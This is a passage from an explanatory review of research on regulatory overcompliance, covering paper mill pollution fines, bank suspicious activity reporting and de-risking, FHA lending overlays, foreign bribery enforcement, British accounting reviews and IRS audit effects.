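All the discharge figures come from the mills. If a fine on a neighbour made managers more afraid to report high numbers, the figures would show the same fall even if actual discharges had not changed. Shimshack and Ward point out that employees who deliberately misreport can go to prison, whereas the company pays the fine for excess pollution. They also compared months with and without an inspector on site and found no significant difference in reported discharges. In the 2005 study, they repeated the comparison for the year after a fine, when managers might be most tempted to lie, and again found no difference in compliance.

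These checks are imperfect. Inspectors had to discuss their plan with the mill's management before they began, so a mill could have cleaned up for the visit without the test detecting it, a limitation acknowledged in the 2005 study. The quantile results help a little, because a mill has an obvious reason to report 95% of its limit when it discharged 105%, but little reason to report 14% when it discharged 17%. Only measurements that the firm doesn't control would settle the question, and some of the workplace and factory studies discussed later have them.

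### Safety margin or overreaction

Nobody asked the mills' managers what they believed, so using the reputation variable means assuming that they noticed the fine and expected more fines as a result. Shimshack and Ward argue that if the variable measures these beliefs imperfectly, the estimated effect will be too small. Their argument is about whether mills responded to a threat, so it can't be used to tell whether they judged the threat correctly.

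The accident test can't settle this either, because mills that overestimate the chance of a fine will also respond most strongly where *F*′ is high.

The fines were small enough to give some reason to suspect overreaction. Spread over 251 mills and 14 years, the 39 fines average about $360 per mill per year. The expected fine was higher in states that issued fines, and higher still just after one, but even ten times that average is small for an industrial plant of this size, so it is surprising that it would change how much a mill discharges.

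The mills' response would make sense if the reductions cost almost nothing. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, note that plants can quickly improve compliance through training, maintenance and closer attention to operations, without buying major equipment. The response would also make sense if violations harm a plant much more than the fine does, as they may through bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator or heavier penalties later. If neither is true, the mills overreacted. The discharge records can't settle this because they don't include the cost of the reductions.

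It would also help to know whether regulators punished a larger share of violations in the year after a fine. If they did not, mills that expected them to were mistaken. But with so few fines, the comparison would be very imprecise.

### Later evidence

Other studies have also found that fines affect firms that did not pay them. Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2018), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied manufacturers under the same law, the Clean Water Act, and found that penalties reduced pollution at other plants under the same regulator. But their 2017 draft also reports that pollution rose at plants in the same industry under a different regulator. They attribute the increase to competition, presumably because plants elsewhere gain sales when their rivals have to spend more on pollution control.

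The 2008 study of paper mills partly used mills in other states as its comparison. If those mills polluted more after the fine, the study overstates how much the fined state's mills cut their pollution, and the national reduction is smaller still.

In their 2018 paper, Shimshack and Ward used later data on large industrial plants to ask whom regulators should threaten. They assume that fining is costly for the regulator. If plants of one type commit *V* violations a year and expect a penalty *P* for each, enforcement costs are proportional to *P* × *V*. When a slightly higher *P* reduces violations at the rate *r*, preventing one more violation costs an amount proportional to

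*V*/*r* − *P*

Suppose a frequent violator has *V* = 4, *P* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, while an occasional violator has *V* = 0.2, *P* = 1 and *r* = 0.05. The frequent violator responds four times as strongly, but preventing a violation costs 18 there and only 3 at the occasional violator, because the regulator rarely has to carry out its threat against a plant with few violations. In Shimshack and Ward's estimates, the difference was more than tenfold. The threat that keeps already compliant mills careful therefore costs little to maintain.

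The newest studies are less encouraging about fines. *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines a California law that requires a penalty of at least $3,000 for certain violations. The state enforced the law inconsistently until 2008, when it began clearing a backlog of more than 12,000 violations. Treves and colleagues compared California's public sewage plants with a mix of plants in 33 other states, weighted to match California's earlier record.

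They measured how far discharges were above or below the limit, so their method could have detected greater overcompliance as well as fewer violations. They found no evidence of an effect on oxygen-depleting waste, solids or ammonia. Bacteria and other pathogens seemed to fall, but the change could have been due to chance. Because they studied only one state, they might have missed an effect as small as the 2.4 points at the paper mills.

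Sewage plants also have less room to respond than paper mills. Their budgets depend on politicians and sometimes on public votes over water rates, and some problems require new equipment. Pismo Beach received about $375,000 in penalties before completing a $14 million overhaul of its plant. Paso Robles received nearly $1 million in penalties while its violations rose from about 10 a year to more than 100, and they fell sharply only after an upgrade in 2016. The crackdown may have worked better where complying cost little. Private permit holders submitted far fewer late reports after 2008, although Treves and colleagues had no other states to compare them with.

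Public ownership doesn't always make plants unresponsive. Earnhart and Jacobson studied 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. According to a University of Kansas summary, IPSR's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, enforcement actions reduced later violations at the government-owned facilities but had no significant effect at the private ones. These findings don't directly contradict the paper mill results, because Earnhart and Jacobson looked at specific deterrence (the effect on the penalised plant itself), whereas the main effect at the mills was on neighbours. They also counted violations, so a private plant that moved from 40% of its limit to 37% would have shown no response.

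### Cleaner water beyond the permit

Extra clean-up can benefit the public even when it results from an overreaction. Cutting pollution below Clean Water Act permit limits can still help, because those limits depend on the available technology and on the type and size of plant. According to official figures cited in the 2005 study, more than 40% of assessed US river and stream miles were unsafe for fishing or swimming.

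The reductions could also be cost-effective for the regulator, since one fine of a few thousand dollars lowers discharges at every mill in the state. The mills' spending and any pollution that moved to other states count against this benefit. The same cut is also worth more where the water is already dirty than where a large, clean river dilutes the waste.

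## Financial regulation: evidence from filings, surveys and enforcement episodes

Unlike a paper mill's permit, much financial regulation sets no numerical limit. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves a crime, and nobody can count the filings that the law didn't require. Researchers usually have to infer overcompliance from how much banks report, which customers and countries firms stop serving, or what managers say in surveys.

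### Reporting everything to avoid a fine

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report money laundering but nothing if it raises a false alarm. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, and it runs in five steps:

1. The transaction is either legal or money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to monitor it. If it does, it gets a signal that is usually right.
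3. The bank decides whether to file a report. The report is too short to convey how strong the suspicion is.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a bad signal and about 1.2% after a good one. Monitoring and filing cost the bank $100 each. A prosecution is worth $20,000 to society, and an investigation that uncovers the truth with probability *I* costs $10,000 × *I*². The government then does best to set *I* equal to the chance that the transaction is laundering.

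If the bank reports only bad signals, the government investigates reported transactions with *I* = 50% and unreported ones with *I* = 1.2%. Now consider a bank that has seen a good signal. Its expected fine for staying silent is the fine, *F*, multiplied by the chance of laundering and the chance that the government finds out. It files anyway if

*F* × (1/82) × (1/82) > $100

which means any fine above about $672,000. The table shows what happens at different fines. The last column is the value of prosecutions minus the costs of investigating, monitoring and filing.

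| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Transactions reported | Laundering prosecuted | Net gain per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $13,000 | Does not monitor | 0% | 10% | $100 |
| About $108,000 to $672,000 | Reports bad signals | 18% | 45% | $333 |
| Above about $672,000 | Reports everything | 100% | 10% | −$100 |

(Between $13,000 and $108,000, the model has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to one course of action.)

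When fines are highest, banks' reports no longer help the government choose its targets, so the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks reported nothing. Society is worse off than with no fines at all because banks still pay to monitor and file.

The bank in the bottom row has judged its risk correctly, so it isn't overreacting. As with the paper mills, though, the records alone wouldn't show that.

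Takáts concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. If a prosecution is worth $30,000 instead of $20,000, the government investigates harder, an unreported case is more likely to come to light, and the bank starts reporting everything once the fine reaches about $448,000. Takáts also suggests that the government might charge banks a fee for each report. A $100 fee would double the cost of filing, and so double the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything.

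### What happens to the reports

Takáts checked the model against American data. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, imposed fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

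This evidence fits the model but has no comparison group. The period includes the September 11, 2001 attacks and the Patriot Act, which changed what banks looked for and probably what prosecutors worked on. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. The excess reporting is therefore an inference. The most direct support for it is FinCEN's 2005 complaint that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

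Filings of suspicious activity reports have kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives totals of 4.3 million for 2022 and 4.8 million for 2025, when three penalty orders, including one against TD Bank, came to more than $1.3 billion. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also shows growth, of about 8%, but gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. The gap between the two totals seems too large for the different year-ends to explain. Growth alone doesn't show that banks report too much, since fraud may be rising or banks may be getting better at spotting it.

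There is no complete count of the suspicious activity reports that investigators use. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes whose investigative subjects appeared in about 20,000 reports in 2025, roughly 0.4% of the year's total. That figure leaves out every other agency, and a report may become useful years later. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports, but investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

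The criminal division of the US tax authority found that in about 89% of the cases it opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. These filings include automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Most filings could still contribute to no investigation, even if most investigations draw on one.

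But only about 12% of those tax cases began with a filing. In the others, investigators presumably had a suspect first and then looked up the name. Takáts's model covers only the choice of whom to investigate, where extra reports get in the way. When investigators search a database for a particular name, a million reports about other people do little harm, and a report that seemed pointless when the bank filed it may even help. Government users ran almost 64 million searches in 2025, so "crying wolf" probably does less damage than the model implies. Extra reports still cost banks money and harm innocent customers. Takáts mentions a bank that wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

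### Italian banks after an inspection

Italy has better data on the quality of reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when the authorities inspected 325 of them. Italy's financial intelligence unit receives the reports and rates the risk of each one from 0 to 5. If inspections only scared banks into filing more, the additional reports should mostly have low ratings.

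Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards, a rise of more than 80%. Gara and colleagues estimated that the inspections themselves increased reporting by only about 18%, or 3.6 reports a quarter, by comparing these banks with uninspected ones weighted to resemble them in size, region and earlier reporting.

Reports the unit rated 3 or higher rose by about 1.7 a quarter and lower-rated ones by about 1.6, so the proportion of high-risk reports hardly changed. Gara and colleagues conclude that inspections produced more information without lowering its quality. The additional high-risk reports probably include some that banks should have been filing all along, which is a genuine compliance gain. But nearly half of the increase was in low-risk reports, and some of those may have been defensive. The ratings don't show how many, because the law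 requires banks to report any transaction they have grounds to suspect, even if it turns out to be harmless.

By the banks' own ratings, high-risk reports rose by 17% and low-risk ones by 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at finding risky transactions, or may have wanted to give that impression. The second explanation looks more likely because the unit's ratings did not shift in the same way.

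The increase came almost entirely from banks that received a reprimand, a sanction or another formal response. A bank that passes its inspection learns that its reporting is adequate. Similarly, one of the studies described earlier found that British taxpayers with clean returns did not report more after an audit.

The authorities did not choose banks to inspect at random, and matching can't adjust for everything a supervisor knows. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, the two bodies whose inspections they were assessing.

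### Work that the law never required

American regulators have identified some overcompliance themselves. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), the answers clarify existing duties without creating new ones. If a bank had been doing unnecessary work because it thought the rules required it, it was therefore overcomplying before the answers were published.

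A bank does not have to report a transaction as suspicious merely because it is close to the $10,000 threshold for automatic cash reports. It also does not have to conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. The text published by the credit union regulator, NCUA (2025), describes the 90-day cycle for reporting continuing activity as only a suggestion from FinCEN. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* advises banks that they can streamline manual reviews they added only because they believed regulators expected them.

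The guidance establishes that such work is excess, but not how much of it banks were doing. Filings after October 2025 might give an idea, though a fall would be hard to interpret because banks that relax their filters may also miss some cases they should report, in which customers illegally split a large deposit to stay under $10,000.

FinCEN (2026) has since proposed a broader rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that the proposal would also add a step before significant supervisory or enforcement actions. If that step made penalties less likely, banks in Takáts's model would respond as they would to lower fines. FinCEN accepted comments until June 9, 2026, and suggested giving banks 12 months to adapt after it issues a final rule.

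### Closed accounts

A bank can file a report and keep the customer, or it can remove the risk altogether by closing the account. Banks had reason to worry about penalties. Between 2009 and 2015, federal agencies imposed about $5.2 billion in penalties on financial institutions for money-laundering violations and $6.8 billion for sanctions violations, according to Martinez's *The Outsized Influence of the FCPA?*, which cites the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress.

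The evidence on withdrawal comes mostly from surveys. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the national banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments on behalf of a bank in another country. A GAO survey published in 2018 estimated that 80% of American banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. An estimated 80% had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted closer regulatory oversight.

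The last answer comes closest to describing overcompliance, since the law allows banks to serve such customers if they manage the risk. But neither survey compared similar banks facing greater and smaller threats of penalties. Bankers who want lighter regulation also have a reason to blame regulators for closures. Some of the closed accounts presumably belonged to money launderers, and closing those would have been a genuine compliance gain.

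The main rival explanation is that these customers didn't earn the banks enough. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury concluded that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions. Enforcement could still matter, because compliance costs reduce a customer's profitability. Suppose a small money-transfer business brings in $5,000 a year, checking its payments costs $3,000 and the expected penalty for missing something is $1,000. The bank earns $1,000 by keeping the account. If it wrongly puts the expected penalty at $3,000, it overreacts by closing the account. If the necessary checks rise to $6,000, it closes the account even though it has estimated the penalty correctly. In both cases a manager could honestly say that the customer was unprofitable.

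The surveys don't compare riskier customers with those who earn the bank equally little but pose almost no laundering risk, such as small local charities with no foreign payments. That comparison could separate the explanations. If banks dropped both groups equally often after the large penalties, enforcement would be an unlikely cause.

### Mortgage lenders and the False Claims Act

Mortgage lending has a clearer benchmark because the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures American home loans with small down payments, publishes the lowest credit score it accepts. Since 2010 it has insured loans with 3.5% down for borrowers who score at least 580, yet many lenders have refused anyone below 620 or 640. Lenders call these additional conditions "overlays". Researchers can measure overcompliance directly as the 40 or 60 points between the lender's minimum and the FHA's.

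It is harder to show that enforcement caused the gap. Under the False Claims Act, a lender that knowingly and falsely certifies that a loan meets FHA rules can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department used this law against several large lenders after the financial crisis. JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $614 million in 2014, and Wells Fargo $1.2 billion in 2016. Lenders complained that they could face ruinous damages for minor mistakes.

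If lenders believed they could be held liable for errors in the paperwork, they had reason to avoid borrowers with low credit scores even when the application was in order. Such borrowers default more often, and the government has a loss to recover only if the loan defaults. An overlay, meaning a credit requirement stricter than the program's own, therefore reduces the lender's risk of liability for errors it has missed.

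But lenders had already tightened their standards after the losses of 2008, before most of these cases. Defaulted loans are also expensive to manage, even when the FHA covers most of the loss. A better test of enforcement's effect would compare FHA loans with loans to similar borrowers that the False Claims Act did not cover, before and after the first large cases. Comparing lenders that the government sued with those it didn't could miss part of the effect, since all FHA lenders faced the same law and could read about the settlements.

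A cut in one lender's FHA loans can also overstate the harm to borrowers. As large banks withdrew from much of FHA lending, nonbank lenders took over most of it, so some borrowers whom a bank refused would have found a loan elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms.

### Leaving countries where bribery is common

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) prohibits companies from bribing foreign officials, but the authorities rarely enforced it in its first two decades. Martinez puts monetary sanctions at about $556 million for 1998–2007 and more than $11 billion for 2008–2017. A company can reduce its risk of sanctions by not paying bribes, or by staying out of countries where officials demand them.

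Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter studied firms from wealthy countries other than the United States that came under pressure from American enforcement. According to Cheng and Jandhyala's summary in *Policing the world?*, these firms invested less in highly corrupt countries after the United States took action. The study compares destinations by corruption risk, so a general fall in foreign investment would not produce the same pattern. Abandoning a mine that would have been profitable only with bribes is what the law intended, whereas abandoning one that would have been profitable without them means giving up a lawful investment. Investment totals include both kinds of withdrawal, so overcompliance remains an inference.

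*Reversing the Resource Curse*, another study by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, suggests that enforcement also changed how companies behaved where they stayed. After American enforcement increased, economic activity grew in African communities near mines and oil fields whose owners were subject to foreign-bribery laws. That would be surprising if companies had only withdrawn. The study measured economic activity by night-time light, which is much harder to manipulate than a compliance report.

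Self-reports of bribery are less reliable. In a preliminary draft, Cheng and Jandhyala use World Bank surveys that happened to be under way in 20 developing countries when American authorities announced a bribery case there. They compare firms interviewed shortly before the announcement with firms interviewed shortly after, assuming that the interview dates were effectively random. The firms interviewed after the announcement reported 27% to 43% less bribery.

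Most of these firms were local businesses outside the reach of the American law. Their answers were also rated as less truthful after the announcement, so Cheng and Jandhyala attribute the fall to firms wanting to look respectable, which would make it cosmetic compliance. Real bribery could even have risen, since local firms sometimes have a reason to pay more bribes when multinationals leave, according to other research they cite.

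Companies also say they avoid business partners because of bribery laws. Martinez cites Dow Jones surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which 65% of respondents had delayed or stopped working with a partner over concerns about these laws. The figures don't measure how many of those partners were corrupt.

Martinez asks whether fear of the FCPA has drawn attention away from other risks. Over seven years, financial institutions paid only $27 million for FCPA violations, compared with $12 billion in money laundering and sanctions cases. If their compliance departments put bribery first, they may have taken too many precautions against it and too few against other risks. Martinez does not claim to prove this. The small FCPA total might mean that banks worried too much about bribery, or that their precautions worked. It is also weak evidence about oil or engineering companies, which deal with foreign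 governments differently.

Companies have reasons not to test whether their anti-bribery programmes work. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, point out that a test might produce evidence for prosecutors or plaintiffs. They found that almost all of the 100 largest American companies publicly describe extensive compliance programmes, but few disclose any systematic attempt to measure the effects. When journalists requested the reports of the monitors who had supervised the engineering company Siemens after its record bribery case, the Justice Department opposed the release, arguing in part that the reports would show competitors how to build an effective programme. Without such data, outsiders can't easily distinguish an effective programme from a cosmetic one.

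### British reviews announced in advance

Researchers get a better comparison when a regulator announces inspections in advance. From 2004 to 2011, the British Financial Reporting Review Panel named the industries whose company accounts it planned to examine in the coming year. Christensen, Maffett and Lisa Yao Liu compared companies in those industries with companies in other industries. Because the panel chose different industries over time, the researchers could observe many companies both with and without the additional scrutiny.

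Chicago Booth's *Increased Enforcement Can Drive Down Stock Values* reports that companies in the chosen industries paid their auditors about $32,000 more, an increase of just over 4% on an average fee of $784,000. The financial statements in their annual reports grew by about 610 words, also 4%. Their shares became about 5% more liquid, meaning easier to trade without moving the price.

The rise in liquidity suggests that at least some of the added text was useful rather than cosmetic, since investors trade more readily when they worry less that others know more than they do. But the study did not check the accounts for errors before and after, so it can't show how much of the additional work corrected real shortfalls.

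Share prices in the chosen industries fell by as much as 1.5% when the panel made its announcements. The researchers conclude that tougher enforcement could leave shareholders worse off on balance. Audit fees can't explain a fall of that size. For a company worth $500 million, 1.5% is $7.5 million, enough to pay the additional fee for more than 200 years. Investors may have expected much larger costs from management time and changed business decisions, which are hard to measure. They may also have feared that the reviews would uncover bad news. In that case, part of the fall corrected prices that had been too high and was not a cost of enforcement.

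The panel did not choose industries at random. It examined retailers most often, for example. If it tended to choose industries that were heading for trouble, some of the rise in fees and the fall in share prices would have happened anyway.

### Less lending or better lending

Inspections of a bank's loans raise a similar problem. If lending falls afterwards, the bank may have become too timid, or it may have stopped making bad loans. Suppose a bank lends $80 million to sound firms and $20 million to failing ones, and an inspection leads it to reduce the total to $95 million. It might have cut lending to every borrower by 5%, or it might have cut lending to the failing firms to $10 million and raised lending to the sound ones to $85 million. Only in the second case has it shifted lending towards the sound firms.

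Andrea Passalacqua and co-authors could tell these cases apart in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* because they had records of individual loans. They studied the Bank of Italy's on-site inspections, using a nearly random part of the selection process. Their comparison is therefore stronger than the one in the study of Italian banks' suspicious transaction reports, which had to rely on matching.

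Inspected banks reclassified more of their loans as non-performing, which suggests that they had been hiding losses. Their lending then shrank temporarily, mainly because they cut credit to underperforming firms. Some banks had apparently kept these firms going with new loans to avoid admitting that the old ones had gone bad. More productive firms received more credit and invested more.

These results could still include some overreaction. A bank might, out of fear, classify a loan as bad when the borrower was only having a difficult year. If firms later repaid the reclassified loans much more often than other non-performing loans, the banks had probably been too strict.

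The inspections may have worked relatively well because inspectors examine particular loans and can show a bank which ones it has misjudged. A bank that reads about a competitor's billion-dollar penalty learns that mistakes are expensive, but it learns much less about which of its own customers are a problem.

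## Tax: evidence from random audits and laboratory experiments

Tax audits are easier to study than bank inspections because tax authorities choose some audits at random and examiners record whether each person reported too little or too much. The most detailed American data come from the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns for each tax year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

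The study by DeBacker and colleagues described earlier uses these audits. It covers returns for 2006 to 2009 and follows people for up to six years after the audited return. The comparison group is a random 0.1% of everyone who filed in the same years. Before the audits, reported income followed similar trends in both groups.

### Errors in both directions

Examiners changed the taxable income on about 60% of the returns that reported any, and about five in six of those changes were upward. Across all returns with taxable income, underreporting averaged about $2,570 per return and overreporting about $150, so people left out roughly $17 for every $1 they wrongly included.

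The balance between underreporting and overreporting differs greatly across lines of the tax return. The table uses the audit results reported by DeBacker and colleagues. For deductions, claiming too much counts as underreporting income, and claiming too little counts as overreporting it.

| Item on the return | Returns with this item that examiners changed | Underreported income (share of changes, average) | Overreported income (share of changes, average) |
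|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 6.5% | 78%, $1,233 | 22%, $116 |
| Income from the person's own business | 73% | 86%, $8,624 | 14%, $1,368 |
| Partnerships, small corporations and rent | 48% | 76%, $6,693 | 24%, $2,210 |
| Capital gains | 17% | 66%, $3,164 | 34%, $945 |
| Deductions | 47% | 60%, $728 | 40%, $947 |

Unreported business income makes up most of the total, but overclaimed and underclaimed deductions almost cancel out, leaving an average correction of only $65. If an audited person later reports more business income, they are probably underreporting less than before. It is much less certain that a drop in their deductions means they are overclaiming less.

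The figures may also understate the excess, because an examiner can question a deduction on the return but may never learn of one the person was entitled to and didn't claim.

### A rise smaller than the errors

Reported taxable income rose by $1,109 a year, or 2.7% of the average. DeBacker and colleagues compare this rise with the average audit adjustment of $4,056, of which it is about 27%. Because the rise is smaller than the amount examiners had found missing, previously hidden income could account for all of it. A rise of $6,000 would have exceeded that amount and made average overcorrection a serious possibility.

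The $4,056 average covers only returns that examiners changed, while the $1,109 average covers everyone the IRS audited, so comparing them understates the later rise relative to the adjustment. Across all returns with taxable income, the average adjustment was about $2,400, so the later rise was closer to half of it than a quarter. That is still well short of overcorrection on average.

However, honest people can overcorrect even when the average rise in reported income is smaller than the original shortfall. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people each hide $4,800 of income and the other 50 report correctly, so the average shortfall is $2,400. After an audit, those who were hiding income each report $1,200 more, and the honest ones each give up $1,000 of lawful deductions. Reported taxable income rises by an average of $1,100, less than half the original shortfall, but $500 of that comes from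 honest people overreporting.

The size of the rise is also uncertain. It ranged from $469 for the 2007 returns to $1,495 for the 2008 returns, and the 2007 figure could be due to chance. DeBacker and colleagues left 2007 out of their pooled estimate because its pattern was so different. They suspect audits varied in strictness from year to year. When they adjusted for measures of strictness, the four estimates became more alike.

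All these figures come from a 2015 draft. In the abstract of their published 2018 article, DeBacker and colleagues describe the increase in tax payments as substantial but don't give an amount. In *Lederman Testimony*, Lederman (2020) told a congressional committee about a recent study of IRS data in which audits raised reported wages by 1.3%, compared with about 0.4% in the draft. If Lederman was quoting the published article, the estimates changed considerably between versions.

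### Did honest filers react?

After the random American audits, 41% of people owed more tax, 7% owed less and just over half owed the same. DeBacker and colleagues found the strongest response among those who owed more. The estimated response in the other two groups was much smaller and nearly always indistinguishable from zero.

This evidence counts against the idea that audits frighten large numbers of honest people into paying tax they don't owe, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. If everyone whose tax did not change had given up $300 of lawful deductions, the overall average would have risen by only about $155, which is less than the pooled estimate's standard error of $184.

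This matches the British result mentioned earlier, in which only people with errors on their returns reacted. Advani and colleagues also found that one in three filers underreported. The effect of an audit lasted at least five years and brought in 1.5 times as much as the audits collected directly. Lederman reports larger estimates, of $4 to $12 for each dollar collected directly, that include the effect on people who were never audited. Such figures include any tax that people overpaid.

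Gemmell and Ratto's *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* found that people with clean returns became less compliant, but this result is harder to interpret. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, point out that the authority chose whom to audit at random, but chance did not determine who had a clean return. If many people with clean returns are close to retirement, for example, their income will soon fall with or without an audit, and comparing them with all unaudited people would make the audit look like the cause. The American results by audit outcome have the same weakness, because nobody knows which unaudited people would have had clean returns.

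To deal with this, Beer and colleagues (2019) built a separate comparison group for each outcome. They studied 2,453 self-employed Americans after ordinary, mostly risk-based audits and matched them with unaudited people who had similar incomes, profits and risk scores. Overall, reported taxable income was about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been one year after the audit, and 2% higher after three years. The averages conceal two opposite responses:

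| Result of the audit | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner assessed more tax | +64% | +44% |
| Examiner did not assess more tax | −15% | −21% |

The audits weren't random, so the method depends on the matching. But the drop among people who passed their audit is large and has several possible explanations.

Some of these people were probably hiding income that the examiner missed, and learned that they could get away with it. Others may have been honest and resented the audit. Beer and colleagues (2019) cite psychological research suggesting that people who feel an authority has been unduly suspicious of them become less willing to pay voluntarily. People may also think they are safe for a while because the IRS has just checked them.

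The drop could also come from taxpayers who stop overcomplying. For example, a self-employed designer might never claim her home office because she fears it would attract attention. If an examiner finds nothing wrong with her return, she might start claiming it. Her reported income would fall, but she would be obeying the law as well as before. Beer and colleagues (2019) measured reported income, not violations, so their data can't distinguish her from someone who has started to cheat.

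### Fear of another audit

DeBacker and colleagues used IRS records to confirm that a random audit did not change a person's chance of being audited again. Anyone who reported more because they expected closer attention was therefore overreacting, despite IRS letters explaining that the selection was random.

DeBacker and colleagues examined whether misunderstanding played a part by comparing people who had different amounts of contact with the IRS. Some received only the first letter before the IRS accepted their return as filed, some exchanged letters with an examiner, and some had an interview. Three years after the audited return, those who had exchanged letters were reporting about $5,000 more taxable income. People who had an interview responded least, perhaps because a conversation made it clearer that the IRS had chosen them at random.

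People whose returns the IRS accepted as filed therefore reacted more than those who had an interview, even though no examiner had corrected their returns. This is the study's best evidence of a response driven by fear alone, but it is weak because the IRS did not assign the three kinds of audit at random. A return that the IRS accepted without further contact may also have contained errors that the person fixed the following year.

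Other comparisons fit the same explanation. The effect faded after three years among people who used a paid tax preparer but persisted among those who did not. It also lasted longer among 25- to 34-year-olds than among older filers. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that people who understand the tax system better are less likely to misread a random audit. But inexperienced people probably also make more honest mistakes, so they can learn more from an audit.

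DeBacker and colleagues cite two field experiments on letters from tax authorities. In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit raised reported income. Manoli and Turner sent letters to American taxpayers and found that receiving a letter mattered much more than its content. If people respond to any letter from the tax authority, a sentence explaining that the audit is random may make little difference.

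Penalties are another source of fear. Hebous and colleagues (2023), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, studied random audits in Norway that carried no penalties, so a person who claimed less after an audit can't have been trying to avoid a second fine.

### Why the effect fades for business income

The response also changed over time, and the change differed by type of income. The table shows estimates by DeBacker and colleagues. Its columns for wages and business income cover only people who had such income in the year of the audited return.

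| Years after the audited return | Taxable income | Wages | Income from own business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$687 | +$332 | +$1,173 |
| 2 | +$1,203 | +$453 | +$1,036 |
| 3 | +$1,425 | +$523 | +$478 |
| 4 | +$1,481 | +$104 | +$4 |
| 5 | +$1,124 | −$41 | −$724 |
| 6 | +$1,191 | +$5 | −$746 |

The first-year estimate understates the effect because many audits were still under way. The estimates for years five and six are less certain than the rest because only the audits of 2006 returns in the pooled sample had been followed for that long.

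Business owners reported much more for two years, but then the effect disappeared and later turned negative. Someone who had learned the rules would presumably keep applying them, so the reversal looks more like fear wearing off, though part of it may come from people who no longer report a business at all.

DeBacker and colleagues offer another explanation, based on what the IRS learns from an audit. Once an examiner establishes that a café earned $60,000, the owner can't easily report $30,000 the next year. Five years later, the café's income could plausibly have changed that much, and the IRS has little idea what the true figure is. Income that barely varies stays predictable for longer. Consistent with this, they found that audits had a smaller effect on groups of people with more variable incomes, and that the difference tended to grow over time.

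If this explanation is right, the audit has made hiding income riskier for a few years, even though the chance of another audit has not changed. In that case, the café owner is not overreacting, and the gain in compliance is genuine but temporary.

### Deductions that people stopped claiming

From the fourth year on, taxable income stayed more than $1,000 higher, which neither wages nor business income can explain. Lower deductions probably explain much of the increase. Americans can deduct either a fixed standard amount or itemised expenses, such as mortgage interest and gifts to charity. Among people who had itemised in the year of the audited return, DeBacker and colleagues found that itemised deductions fell by $563 in the first year and by about $2,500 in the fifth.

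The drop in mortgage interest, which reached $1,069 in the fifth year, is the most surprising result. Lenders report this interest to the IRS, so false claims are easy to detect and there should have been few to correct.

One explanation is that some people stopped itemising. Suppose a couple has $13,000 of deductible expenses and the standard deduction is $11,000. If they take the standard deduction to avoid another dispute, they overreport their taxable income by $2,000. But if the examiner had shown that only $10,000 of their expenses qualified, the standard deduction would be the correct choice. In both cases, mortgage interest would disappear from their return.

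The auditors' figures on errors in deductions don't settle whether the couple's later returns were right. Those deductions averaged only $2,418 per return that claimed them, which is too small for itemised deductions. Only a random re-audit could show whether the later returns were right.

### Low earners who stop claiming a tax credit

In tax, the clearest candidate for a case of withdrawal is the earned income tax credit, a wage top-up for low earners. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) cites official estimates that 23% to 32% of the money claimed was in error between 2006 and 2022, and that 43% to 50% of claimants asked for too much. The rules are hard to follow. Whether a child counts depends on age, family relationship and where the child lives, and the official guide is 38 pages long.

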